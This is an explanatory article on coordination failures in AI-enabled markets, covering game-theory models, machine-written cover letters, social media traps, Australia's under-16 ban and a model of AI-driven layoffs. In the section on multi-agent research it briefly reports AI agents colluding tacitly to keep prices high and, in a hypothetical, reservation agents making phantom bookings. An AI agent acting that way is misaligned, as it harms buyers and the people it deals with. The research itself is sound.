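# Coordination failures in AI-enabled markets and platforms

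## How reasonable choices add up to collective harm

A coordination failure occurs when people or organisations each make a choice that is reasonable for them, but the combined result is worse for the group than a joint choice would have been. A small example comes from the freelance platform Freelancer.com, which on 19 April 2023 gave some of its workers a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. Workers had good reason to use it, since the letters fitted the job description better and may have brought a few more replies. But employers had valued a well-fitted letter partly because they could learn something about the writer from the effort it took. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for work on the platform. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%.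 It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' past ratings instead, which may favour workers who already have some.

It is less clear how much harm this did. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and the combined gain to workers and employers fell by about 1%. In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the launch. So the harm measured so far is mostly in who gets the work. Some workers gained, so "worse for the group" here means a lower total, whereas in other cases every participant loses.

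Nobody in the job market meant any harm, and the same is true of coordination failures generally. They can arise wherever AI systems make or shape many separate choices, such as petrol prices, drivers' routes, trades and the order of posts in a feed. Malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, is a different problem and needs different defences.

Two terms from economics help explain this harm. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. It can still be bad for everyone in it. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a person doesn't take into account when making a choice. For example, each freelancer who sends a machine-written letter makes everyone's letters slightly less informative, but has no reason to consider that loss.

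### Three types of coordination failure

Coordination failures differ in how one participant's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, two firms about to release competing products can each test carefully or rush. Each earns 4 if both test carefully and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 3, and the careful firm earns nothing because it reaches the market late. In the table, the first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

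| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two stable equilibria. If its rival is careful, a firm earns 4 by taking care and 3 by rushing, so it takes care. If its rival rushes, the firm earns 2 by rushing and 0 by taking care, so it rushes too. Both firms prefer the careful equilibrium but may still fail to reach it, because taking care is the better choice only if the other firm does the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival takes care. Taking care then earns 4*p* on average, while rushing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Taking care does at least as well only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either should rush, since rushing then earns 2.5 on average and taking care earns only 2.

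Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is the standard example of an assurance problem, in which everyone would make the better choice if they were sure the others would too. Trust or a credible signal can be enough to solve it. If a firm lets its rival watch the tests, and this raises the rival's estimate of *p* from 1/2 to 3/4, taking care becomes the rival's better choice even though the payoffs haven't changed.

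If the reward for rushing past a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first product to arrive takes most of the customers, rushing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm that rushes earns 5 rather than 4 if its rival takes care, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival rushes. In the only equilibrium left, both firms rush and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both took care. This is a social dilemma, and its two-player form is the prisoner's dilemma. Even a firm that fully believes its rival's promise of care earns 1 more by rushing, so in theory talking doesn't help and the payoffs have to change.

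A fine of more than 2 for haste makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma back into an assurance problem. With a fine of 1.5, a hasty firm earns 3.5 against a careful rival, less than the 4 it would earn by taking care, but against a hasty rival it still earns more by rushing. A fine in this range may therefore work only if firms also have some reason to trust each other. Firms that face each other repeatedly can sometimes create the penalty themselves by threatening to rush in future, if they are patient and likely to notice when a rival rushes.

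In a congestion problem, a choice loses value as more people make it, so acting alike causes harm and spreading out reduces it. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, and the trip on each takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every five cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, everyone arrives in 20 minutes. If they all hear that one road is clear and take it, everyone needs 30 minutes while the other road is empty.

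Traffic can reach an equilibrium, where no driver would save time by switching roads, and still waste time overall. Consider a hundred drivers who can take either a detour that always takes 30 minutes or a short road on which each car delays every other car by 12 seconds. Drivers prefer the short road as long as it is quicker, so they all end up on it and take 30 minutes each. If half of them used the detour, they would lose nothing, the other half would save ten minutes, and the average trip would fall to 25 minutes. Researchers call the ratio of the two averages, 30 to 25, the price of anarchy. The delay each driver causes others is an externality, and a toll would make drivers take it into account.

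A remedy that works for one type of problem can fail or backfire in another. A public pledge to do what the others do solves the assurance problem for the two firms, but it fails in the social dilemma and sends all hundred drivers into the same traffic jam.

### Where the ideas come from

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Schelling (1973) used one kind of diagram to represent many such situations. For a choice between two options, he drew two curves showing how the value of each option changes with the number of other people who pick it. If one curve is always higher, that option is best whatever the others do, and a social dilemma can result. If the curves cross, the best choice depends on how many others pick each option.

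Schelling took his title from ice hockey players who went without helmets even after a well-known player suffered a serious brain injury. One player announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but did not. Another told *Newsweek* that he did not wear one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. That remark describes an assurance problem. But many players also believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and if that is true whatever the others wear, the problem is a social dilemma. A league rule solves either problem, so its success does not show which one the players faced.

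Schelling also asked how many people must hold back before they benefit from doing so, even if everyone else carries on as before. A modest coalition is enough for some problems, but for others no coalition may be large enough. For example, if enough ships hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers gains by limiting its own catch. He noted that enforcement usually depends on whether others can see individual choices or only the total.

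Two standard examples of the social dilemma come from 1960s works by Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) discusses them together. Olson wrote about public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they contributed. Each person gives up something to contribute but adds little to the total, so each gains by leaving it to others. Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each gains by adding an animal, whatever the others do, until overgrazing lowers the yield of every herd.

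Hardin's herders have no way to agree on limits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which real people had found one. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers that her research programme compared, 33 had informal rules about who could fish and where. Specific rules varied too much from place to place to explain success, so Ostrom looked for broader conditions that long-lived arrangements shared:

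- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more also bear more of the costs.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
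- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers.

A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the list.

Ostrom's laboratory work also found that talking can help people cooperate in a social dilemma. Groups of eight decided how much to invest in a shared resource. A group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Theory predicted 64, and players who could not communicate invested even more. When they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nobody could enforce the promise. Groups that talked and also chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible return. The pessimistic prediction held only where people could not communicate and did not know one another's reputations. Many digital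 markets come close to those conditions. On Freelancer.com, for example, the bidders for a job come from a pool of over 83 million users.

In macroeconomics, "coordination failure" often has a narrower meaning. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, apply it to an economy stuck in a bad equilibrium when a better one exists. They trace this to strategic complementarity, which means that each person has more reason to increase their effort when others increase theirs. For example, if a team's output depends on its least industrious member, nobody gains by working harder than the rest, and the team can settle at almost any level of effort. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025), in *Coordinating business cycles*, use the term in the same way for firms whose production is more profitable when other firms produce more. Under this definition, only assurance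 problems qualify, because a social dilemma has no better equilibrium. The broader meaning, which covers all three types, is common in work on AI.

### How researchers classify failures among AI systems

AI agents are systems that take actions on someone's behalf, such as buying or driving. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures among these agents by the agents' goals and by whether society wants them to cooperate. They call it miscoordination when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each followed its own convention correctly, but the conventions conflicted, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations.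 Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

In the same scheme, conflict covers every case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Collusion means that agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as when sellers keep prices high. They may do this without an agreement or any communication, which economists call tacit collusion.

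This scheme's categories only partly match the three types. The social dilemma is a form of conflict. An assurance problem may count as either miscoordination or conflict, depending on how closely the participants' interests match. Collusion fits none of the types, because the sellers have solved their own coordination problem at the buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, because the agents' own goals diverge from the outcome people want.

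*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five failure modes. Three involve an opponent who exploits another system's blind spots, feeds it false or filtered data, or takes control of it directly. The other two can happen without any intent to harm. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee. Manheim's examples include fishing fleets that each see only their local stock until the whole population collapses, and two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. In what Manheim calls coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when research groups spend so much effort competing for grants that less remains for research. Accidental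 steering covers a problem that the care-or-haste game leaves out, because the firms in that game know the payoffs, while the fleets may not know that they are approaching a threshold.

Dasdan offers a checklist for the hardest cases, which the paper calls structural tragedies. It has five conditions:

1. There are several independent actors, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and advantage-seeking, and the pursuit of advantage harms the others.
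3. Advantage-seeking pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Obstacles such as the lack of a common authority, or conduct that is hard to verify, stand in the way of enforcement.

A computer-checked proof shows that conditions 3 and 4 together guarantee a single equilibrium, which is worse for everyone than universal restraint.

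The November 2026 version of the paper narrows an earlier claim that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The claim holds for identical actors but can fail for unequal ones. Suppose that, of the two firms, A earns 3 by rushing past a careful rival and B earns 5. B rushes whatever A does. A would take care if B did, but it knows B will not, so it rushes too. The outcome is the same as in the full dilemma, although only B has a dilemma's payoffs. Restraint may therefore be hard to achieve even when most firms in a market would prefer it.

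The checklist is also limited in what it can prove, because Dasdan states the enforcement condition only informally and treats the claim that such tragedies persist as a hypothesis. Some textbook cases also don't meet condition 3. In a bank run, for example, withdrawing one's money makes sense only if others are likely to withdraw theirs. That makes it an assurance problem, and deposit insurance works because insured savers no longer need to worry about what the others will do.

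### What AI changes

Coordination failures are far older than AI, but AI can change the speed, number, similarity and cost of the choices that lead to them. Well-made AI systems do not prevent these failures. As *Institutional AI* (2026) puts it, "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives some evidence for this, describing a comparison in which organisations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although all ran on models trained to follow the same written principles. The paper grants that such studies have not shown each agent to be faultless on its own, so interaction between agents may not explain all of the difference in ethics scores.

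Speed matters because most remedies are slow. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco on which rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Prices surge and tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, even though every system does well by its own measure. The scenario reflects a real difference in pace, since developers can change a model's behaviour in days, while laws, habits and working routines take months or years to catch up. Ostrom's fishers had time to notice a problem and argue about it, whereas software that responds within seconds can go through many rounds of action and reaction before anyone checks on it.

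Scale creates a different problem, because a company can copy a trained model cheaply and one agent can bargain with thousands of others at once. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sells licences for a creator's work. When a dozen other agents request the same item at the same time, the seller's agent mistakes this for high demand and raises the price. Deals that would have suited both sides can then fall through without anyone breaking a rule, and the number of simultaneous negotiations makes the cause hard to trace. Scale also strains shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines groups of language-model agents that draw on a common energy supply, where each agent's efforts to keep itself running can add up to overuse that undermines those efforts.

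Similarity among AI systems can help or hurt, depending on the type of problem. In what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same or similar models, so their choices and errors coincide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that systems with the same models, data or instructions can make the same mistake without trying to coordinate. This is the worst possible pattern in the two-road example, since a hundred drivers with one adviser may all take the same turn. In an assurance problem, similarity can be an advantage. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents built on the same underlying model may find it easier to predict one another. The emergency-vehicle experiment fits that idea, since the unspecialised models, which had not learned rival conventions, rarely got in the way. More variety among AI systems would therefore help with traffic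 but might make it harder to settle on a convention.

Cover letters used to take effort to write, which limited how many applications a person could send and made each letter some evidence of motivation. Applicants can now look highly motivated with almost no effort, which Kessler, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), calls "cheap talk." *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues more broadly that AI can make an action so easy that it overwhelms systems built for human-scale input. Freelancer.com already limits applications, allowing six bids a month for free members and up to 100 on the plan that first included the writing tool. These limits can help with congestion on the platform, where the average job in the study drew about 51 bids. But they don't restore what a letter used to reveal, because the tool still lets members write each one with almost no effort.

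## Social media and AI homework tools: buying what one wishes did not exist

The harm from a machine-written cover letter falls on other people in the same job market. A popular app can also harm people who don't use it, because they miss what their friends see and talk about there. If that harm is large enough, people may join an app they wish nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They looked for one in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, who put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram.

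### What students would pay or accept

The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to close their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and closing it for a given sum, until the answers narrowed the student's minimum to a $20 range. A computer would then draw a random offer for one student at each university, who would close the account and receive the full offer only if it was above their minimum. Overstating the minimum therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could lose the student a worthwhile deal. On average, TikTok users needed $55 to close their accounts.

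The researchers then described a larger study that would offer all participating students at the same university money to close their accounts. With fewer fellow students on TikTok, the average user needed only $39 to leave. The difference measures how much of the app's value depends on other students using it.

In the last step, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participating students, including the chooser, closed their accounts or nobody did. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss, so the chooser did not need to worry about them. Instead of asking for money, users would now pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off, and 60% would pay at least something. Students who did not use TikTok would pay more, an average of $65. Across both groups, the average was $43.

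In the table, a positive number is the payment students need and a negative number is what they would pay.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits alone | $55 | $47 |
| A user quits when others have an offer to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students quit (users only) | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participating students quit (users and non-users) | −$43 | −$9 |

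The Instagram result is weaker. Only 46% of its users would pay for a shutdown, and the sample included just 25 non-users.

Students had little reason to answer carefully unless they believed a shutdown might happen, so the researchers promised to carry one out at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students. They would check profiles and screenshots of app use. If the chosen student returned to the app early, the shutdown would end for everyone and that student would get nothing. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching the two-thirds target at about 45%.

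No campus came close to the target, which was always unlikely to be met because the company that recruited the students had only about 7% of undergraduates at these colleges on its panel. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception." They also found that students who thought a shutdown more likely were no less willing to pay for it, so disbelief probably did not produce the result. Even so, the students were putting a price on something none of them had experienced.

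### Why the usual measure misses the harm

Economists often value a free app by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. The question assumes that everyone else keeps using the app, so it compares using TikTok with being the only one without it. The $55 users would require to give up TikTok therefore includes both the value they get from the app and the harm of being left out.

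Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of using TikTok when a share *X* of other students use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off it, both relative to a campus without TikTok. The usual measure is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), which is $55. Based on the shutdown price, *u*(1, *X*) is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. The average user is $24 worse off than on a campus without TikTok, but would be $79 worse off if they were the only person to leave. The usual measure works well for most products because the value of going without them does not depend on who else buys them.

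The same figures suggest which type of coordination failure this is. If all the other students left TikTok, staying off it would be worth $0 to a student, and using it would be worth $39.

| Value to the average user | Others use TikTok | Others quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses TikTok** | −$24 | $39 |
| **Quits** | −$79 | $0 |

A student is $55 better off using TikTok if the others use it and $39 better off if they don't. Yet everyone would prefer that all quit rather than that all use it, which makes this a social dilemma. It would be an assurance problem only if using TikTok after the others had quit brought no gain or a loss. Bursztyn and colleagues tentatively draw a similar conclusion. They suggest that helping students to coordinate may not be enough, and that some may enjoy having access to trends when others at their college do not.

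The table is a simplification. Its $39 figure applies when other students also have an offer to quit, but some might refuse, and people outside the campus would still be on TikTok. Its averages also hide differences between people. Only 8% of TikTok users would quit alone without payment, but about 28% would if others also had an offer to quit. For some users, then, the problem looks more like one of assurance.

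### Objections to the trap

The students who took part may dislike social media more than most students do. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join the experiment. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined. The averages therefore probably overstate the harm to students in general, though some of those who declined clearly share the dislike. Most of the participants were women, and none were children or older adults.

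Four weeks without an app on one campus is also very different from a world in which the app does not exist. When the researchers asked about such a world, 33% of the TikTok users in the sample and 57% of the Instagram users preferred it, which means they use a product they wish did not exist. By comparison, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for the four-week shutdown. Some of the TikTok users who would pay may just want a month off with their classmates.

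The researchers repeated the experiment with maps apps to check whether students would pay to switch off any technology, out of dislike for large companies or for other people's phones. On average, students wanted money to accept a campus-wide shutdown of maps, and only 5% preferred a world without the apps. They did ask for less money to quit together than to quit alone, so general dislike may account for part of the effect, but the drop was significantly larger for Instagram.

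The range of possible answers also differed, because only the shutdown question allowed large negative values. The researchers therefore assumed that everyone willing to quit alone for nothing would have paid more than $200 to do so. Even under that assumption, the average payment needed to quit alone was positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

The stated reasons are harder to interpret, because people may not always know why they keep scrolling. Among users who preferred a world without the app, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it for fear of missing out. Another 33% on TikTok mentioned addiction. According to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use. But addiction alone does not easily explain why people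 would pay for a joint shutdown while demanding money to quit alone, though it could if they found it easier to stay off when their friends were off too.

Students may also be willing to pay for a shutdown because they hope their friends will move to an app they like better. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people value other social apps substantially more if a ban removes everyone from TikTok than if only they leave. Some of the $24 may therefore reflect this hope. However, nearly all the students already used several platforms, and those who used only one were even more willing to pay for a shutdown, although there were only 23 of them. If friends do move together, a remedy aimed at one app may recreate the trap on another.

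None of these experiments measures how much AI ranking contributes. TikTok relies heavily on an algorithm that recommends videos from strangers, while Instagram relies more on existing friendships. The algorithm may not be the reason for the larger losses on TikTok, since the apps differ in many other ways and Instagram users mentioned missing out most often. A proper test would change the ranking while keeping the number of users the same.

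Traps can arise without AI. In a separate survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who owned luxury-brand products preferred a world without those brands. AI ranking could still make a trap worse by promoting the posts people would most regret missing.

### Parents and AI homework tools

The pressure to use AI homework tools comes from competition at school. A parent may worry that a chatbot will weaken a teenager's skills, but also that a teenager without one will fall behind. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues studied this conflict in experiments with about 2,000 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom (*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, *PNAS*, 2026).

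Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, that their child could use for schoolwork. They gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 would receive either the subscription or cash, depending on the price they had given for the scenario closest to actual use. The average price rose by $1.83 for each 10-percentage-point increase in peer use, or by about $11 (more than 60%) from the lowest scenario to the highest.

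In the main experiment, all parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students use it. A randomly selected group also read a warning about high school students who had learned with unrestricted access to GPT and then scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test without it. On average, parents who read the warning expected AI to do harm, while the others expected a benefit. Of those who read the warning, 57% wanted no student to be allowed AI tools, compared with 44% of the others. But the warning hardly changed what parents would pay for AI tools for their own child.

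Bursztyn and colleagues explain this as a rat race. A warning about long-term harm makes a general ban more attractive but does not remove the short-term disadvantage of being the only child without AI. When asked to explain their choice, about 20% of the parents who favoured a ban while letting their own child use AI gave reasons of this kind.

There was little sign that parents instead took other families' use as evidence that the tools are good. If they did, higher use should improve their opinion of AI and reduce support for a ban. But support for a ban was about the same whether parents imagined 20% or 80% of teenagers using AI, and telling parents that use was 80% rather than 40% did not significantly change how they rated the product. The test of support for a ban had only 200 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

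The design has other weak points. Only 49.9% of parents passed a question about how the pricing worked, and the researchers excluded the rest. Those who remained saw all four scenarios together, which may have encouraged them to raise their price from one to the next. The finding that warnings don't affect demand also depends partly on context, since the warning reduced demand somewhat more in a second experiment that left out the sentence about short-term benefits.

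Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which parents would want the subscription even if no other child used AI. In the lowest scenario, 20% of other children used it. The reported increase implies that parents would still pay roughly $17 or $18 in that scenario, which fits a dilemma. But in a follow-up survey, most parents said they would not let their child use AI if their child's peers did not. If they meant it, they face an assurance problem, and they could mostly follow a school rule without enforcement as long as they trusted each other to follow it. If they would quietly buy the subscription anyway, the school would have to enforce the rule.

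### Remedies for a product market trap

Warnings alone are unlikely to reduce demand for homework tools, so Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools act for all families at once. A school could limit the use of unrestricted chatbots or adopt a more structured tool for everyone. The experiment on which the warning was based also tested an AI tutor that helped students work through problems without giving them the solutions. The tutor did little or no harm to their later results, so schools may be able to offer AI help without much harm to learning.

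*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) puts most weight on design. A company can attract users by improving its app or by making life worse for people who stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. Regulators could examine features like these or require fewer notifications by default, and EU law already requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Such rules aim to shrink the $79 loss, cited earlier, from being the only one to leave.

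A tax would address the dilemma directly. If everyone were like the average TikTok user in the experiment, a charge of more than $55 for four weeks would make quitting the better choice whatever others did. A charge between $39 and $55 would only turn the dilemma into an assurance problem. Real users differ, so even a small charge might persuade the least enthusiastic to leave, reducing the pressure on others. It would also hurt people who stay because they enjoy the app. Platforms could offset the tax by paying users, and nobody has the data on the wider population needed to set a sensible rate.

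Bursztyn and colleagues also favour voluntary arrangements, such as agreed hours offline or phone-free events. Some of them founded a company, Nomo, that organises shared time away from social media, so they have a commercial interest in this remedy. The remedy is also in tension with their finding that users still value TikTok when others leave. Friends who spend an evening together can see who picks up a phone, which may be enough to hold them to a promise, but people across a whole campus can't monitor each other so easily.

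Compulsory limits mostly apply to children. By early 2026, 34 US states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools. The researchers are more doubtful about bans for adults, many of whom benefit from the apps. They also think breaking up large platforms might not help, since people can feel left out of several small networks as well as one big one.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

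Australia has gone further than school phone rules. Since 10 December 2025, it has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to a policy brief by the German research cluster ECONtribute (2026), but children face no penalty. By mid-December, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

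The effect on children has been much smaller than that number suggests. The first official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026) by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys from before the ban with a follow-up of about 1,000 parents and children three months into it. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with at least one account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* reported that use fell even less, from almost 86% to just above 81%. Most children noticed little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities.

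This is a weak test of a collective shutdown, because most children never experienced one. Of those who still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Claiming to be 16 or older was another common way to keep an account. As side effects, children used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

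The changes in expectations were more encouraging. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These changes are modest, and comparing surveys from before and after the ban can't show that the ban caused all of them. But they are the changes one would hope to see if families had been waiting for others to act first.

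*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 835 Australian teenagers, conducted four months after the country's social media ban began. Only about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. Teenagers said that about two-thirds of their peers would have to stop using social media before they would stop themselves. They also saw those who obeyed the ban as less popular, which gives others little reason to copy them. The researchers therefore expect compliance to fall unless the government also addresses social norms and individual incentives.

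The Australians' two-thirds threshold describes an assurance problem, whereas the American students' $39 points to a social dilemma. The Australians were younger and answering a hypothetical question about obeying a law, while the Americans were naming a price for giving up one app for a month. Both groups probably also include some people who would follow their friends off social media and others who would stay regardless.

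If most teenagers would leave if their friends did, stricter age checks might be needed only until enough have left. If many still want an account after their friends leave, platforms will have to keep checking. eSafety plans further surveys at 12 and 24 months, which should show whether compliance grows as age checks improve and whether it then lasts.

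## Replacing workers with AI: a model in which every firm loses

A company that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but the laid-off workers then have less to spend, and part of that lost spending would have gone to other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which every firm faces this choice. Each firm automates more than is good for the firms as a group, even though all of them foresee the loss of customers. This is a theoretical prediction that nobody has yet observed in a real economy.

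### How much each firm automates

The model has *N* identical firms. A worker performs a task for a wage *w*, and AI performs it for a lower cost *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task adds a larger extra cost because it is harder to hand over to AI. The parameter *k* measures how quickly this extra cost rises. A firm that automates a share *α* of its tasks pays an extra *kα*²/2 for every task it has, automated or not.

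Each automated task eliminates one worker's job. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover a share *η* of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. The industry therefore loses sales of *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* for each automated task. The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving *s* but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales.

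The firm gains *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* from each additional task it automates. It stops automating more when this gain reaches zero, at a rate of (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss *ℓ* and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. Suppose also that workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of the income they lose, so *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With five firms and *k* = 1, each firm bears a fifth of that loss, or 0.07, and automates 63% of its tasks. The best rate for all five is 35%.

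When every firm automates the same share, each gains (*s* − *ℓ*)*α* − *kα*²/2 per task position compared with no automation. That is about 0.061 at the 35% rate but 0.022 at 63%, so at the higher rate firms lose almost two-thirds of the possible gain. Workers' total income, including what they recover, also falls, to 76% of its original level at the lower rate and 56% at the higher.

The firms in this example still earn slightly more than they did before AI, but they would earn less if AI cost 0.7 and further tasks were no harder to automate. Each automated task would then save 0.3 but cost the industry 0.35 in sales. The firm automating the task would bear only 0.07 of that loss, so every firm would automate everything, and all five would earn 0.05 less per task than if none had automated.

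### Why talking does not help

In the first example, one firm's gain per task position depends on what the other four do:

| | Others automate 35% | Others automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| **Firm automates 63%** | 0.100 | 0.022 |

A firm earns about 0.039 more by automating 63%, whatever the others do, so this is a social dilemma. A firm that held back alone would earn less than before AI arrived. It would lose customers because of its rivals' layoffs and save less on wages than they did.

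Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that the problem is "a true externality rather than a coordination failure that communication could resolve." They use "coordination failure" in the narrower sense that covers only assurance problems. Even if every chief executive in the industry agreed that the layoffs were excessive, the payoffs in the table would not change.

### More competition, more automation

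A monopolist makes all the industry's sales, so it bears the whole loss and automates at the best rate. The more firms there are, the smaller the part of the loss that each one bears. With the other values unchanged, the example gives these results:

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Gain per task position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 |
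| Very many | almost 70% | almost 0 |

The model is a poor argument for monopoly because its firms always produce the same amount. A real monopolist could cut output to raise prices.

Better AI can widen the gap further. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm also expects to take sales from its rivals by automating. This gives each firm another reason to automate, even though the gains cancel out when all of them do.

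Dasdan finds a similar problem in working hours. When workers become more productive, a firm can shorten their hours or produce more. Dasdan's model assumes that the market's total revenue is fixed, so a firm can increase its sales only by taking them from rivals. Under certain conditions on each firm's hours and market share, every firm expands, although firms and workers would all be better off if none did. This might help explain why US output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of fixed revenue, since firms in a growing market can expand without taking each other's customers.

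### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. A policy reduces automation in their model only if it changes what a firm earns by automating one more task. A basic income doesn't, because everyone receives it whether or not they have a job, so it adds the same amount to sales however much firms automate. A tax on profits also fails to reduce automation, because the same automation rate maximizes profit before and after tax.

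Retraining helps because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If laid-off workers recovered 60% of their income instead of 30%, the gap in the example would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16. If they recovered all of it, the gap would close, and if their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. The paper's claim that only a tax can close the gap therefore assumes that retraining doesn't fully restore workers' income. Past evidence supports that assumption, since laid-off workers have usually had large and lasting earnings losses.

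Profit sharing also helps a little, because workers spend part of their share in the industry. But the firms in the example would still automate 58% of tasks even if they gave workers all their profits. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only 10 cents in sales.

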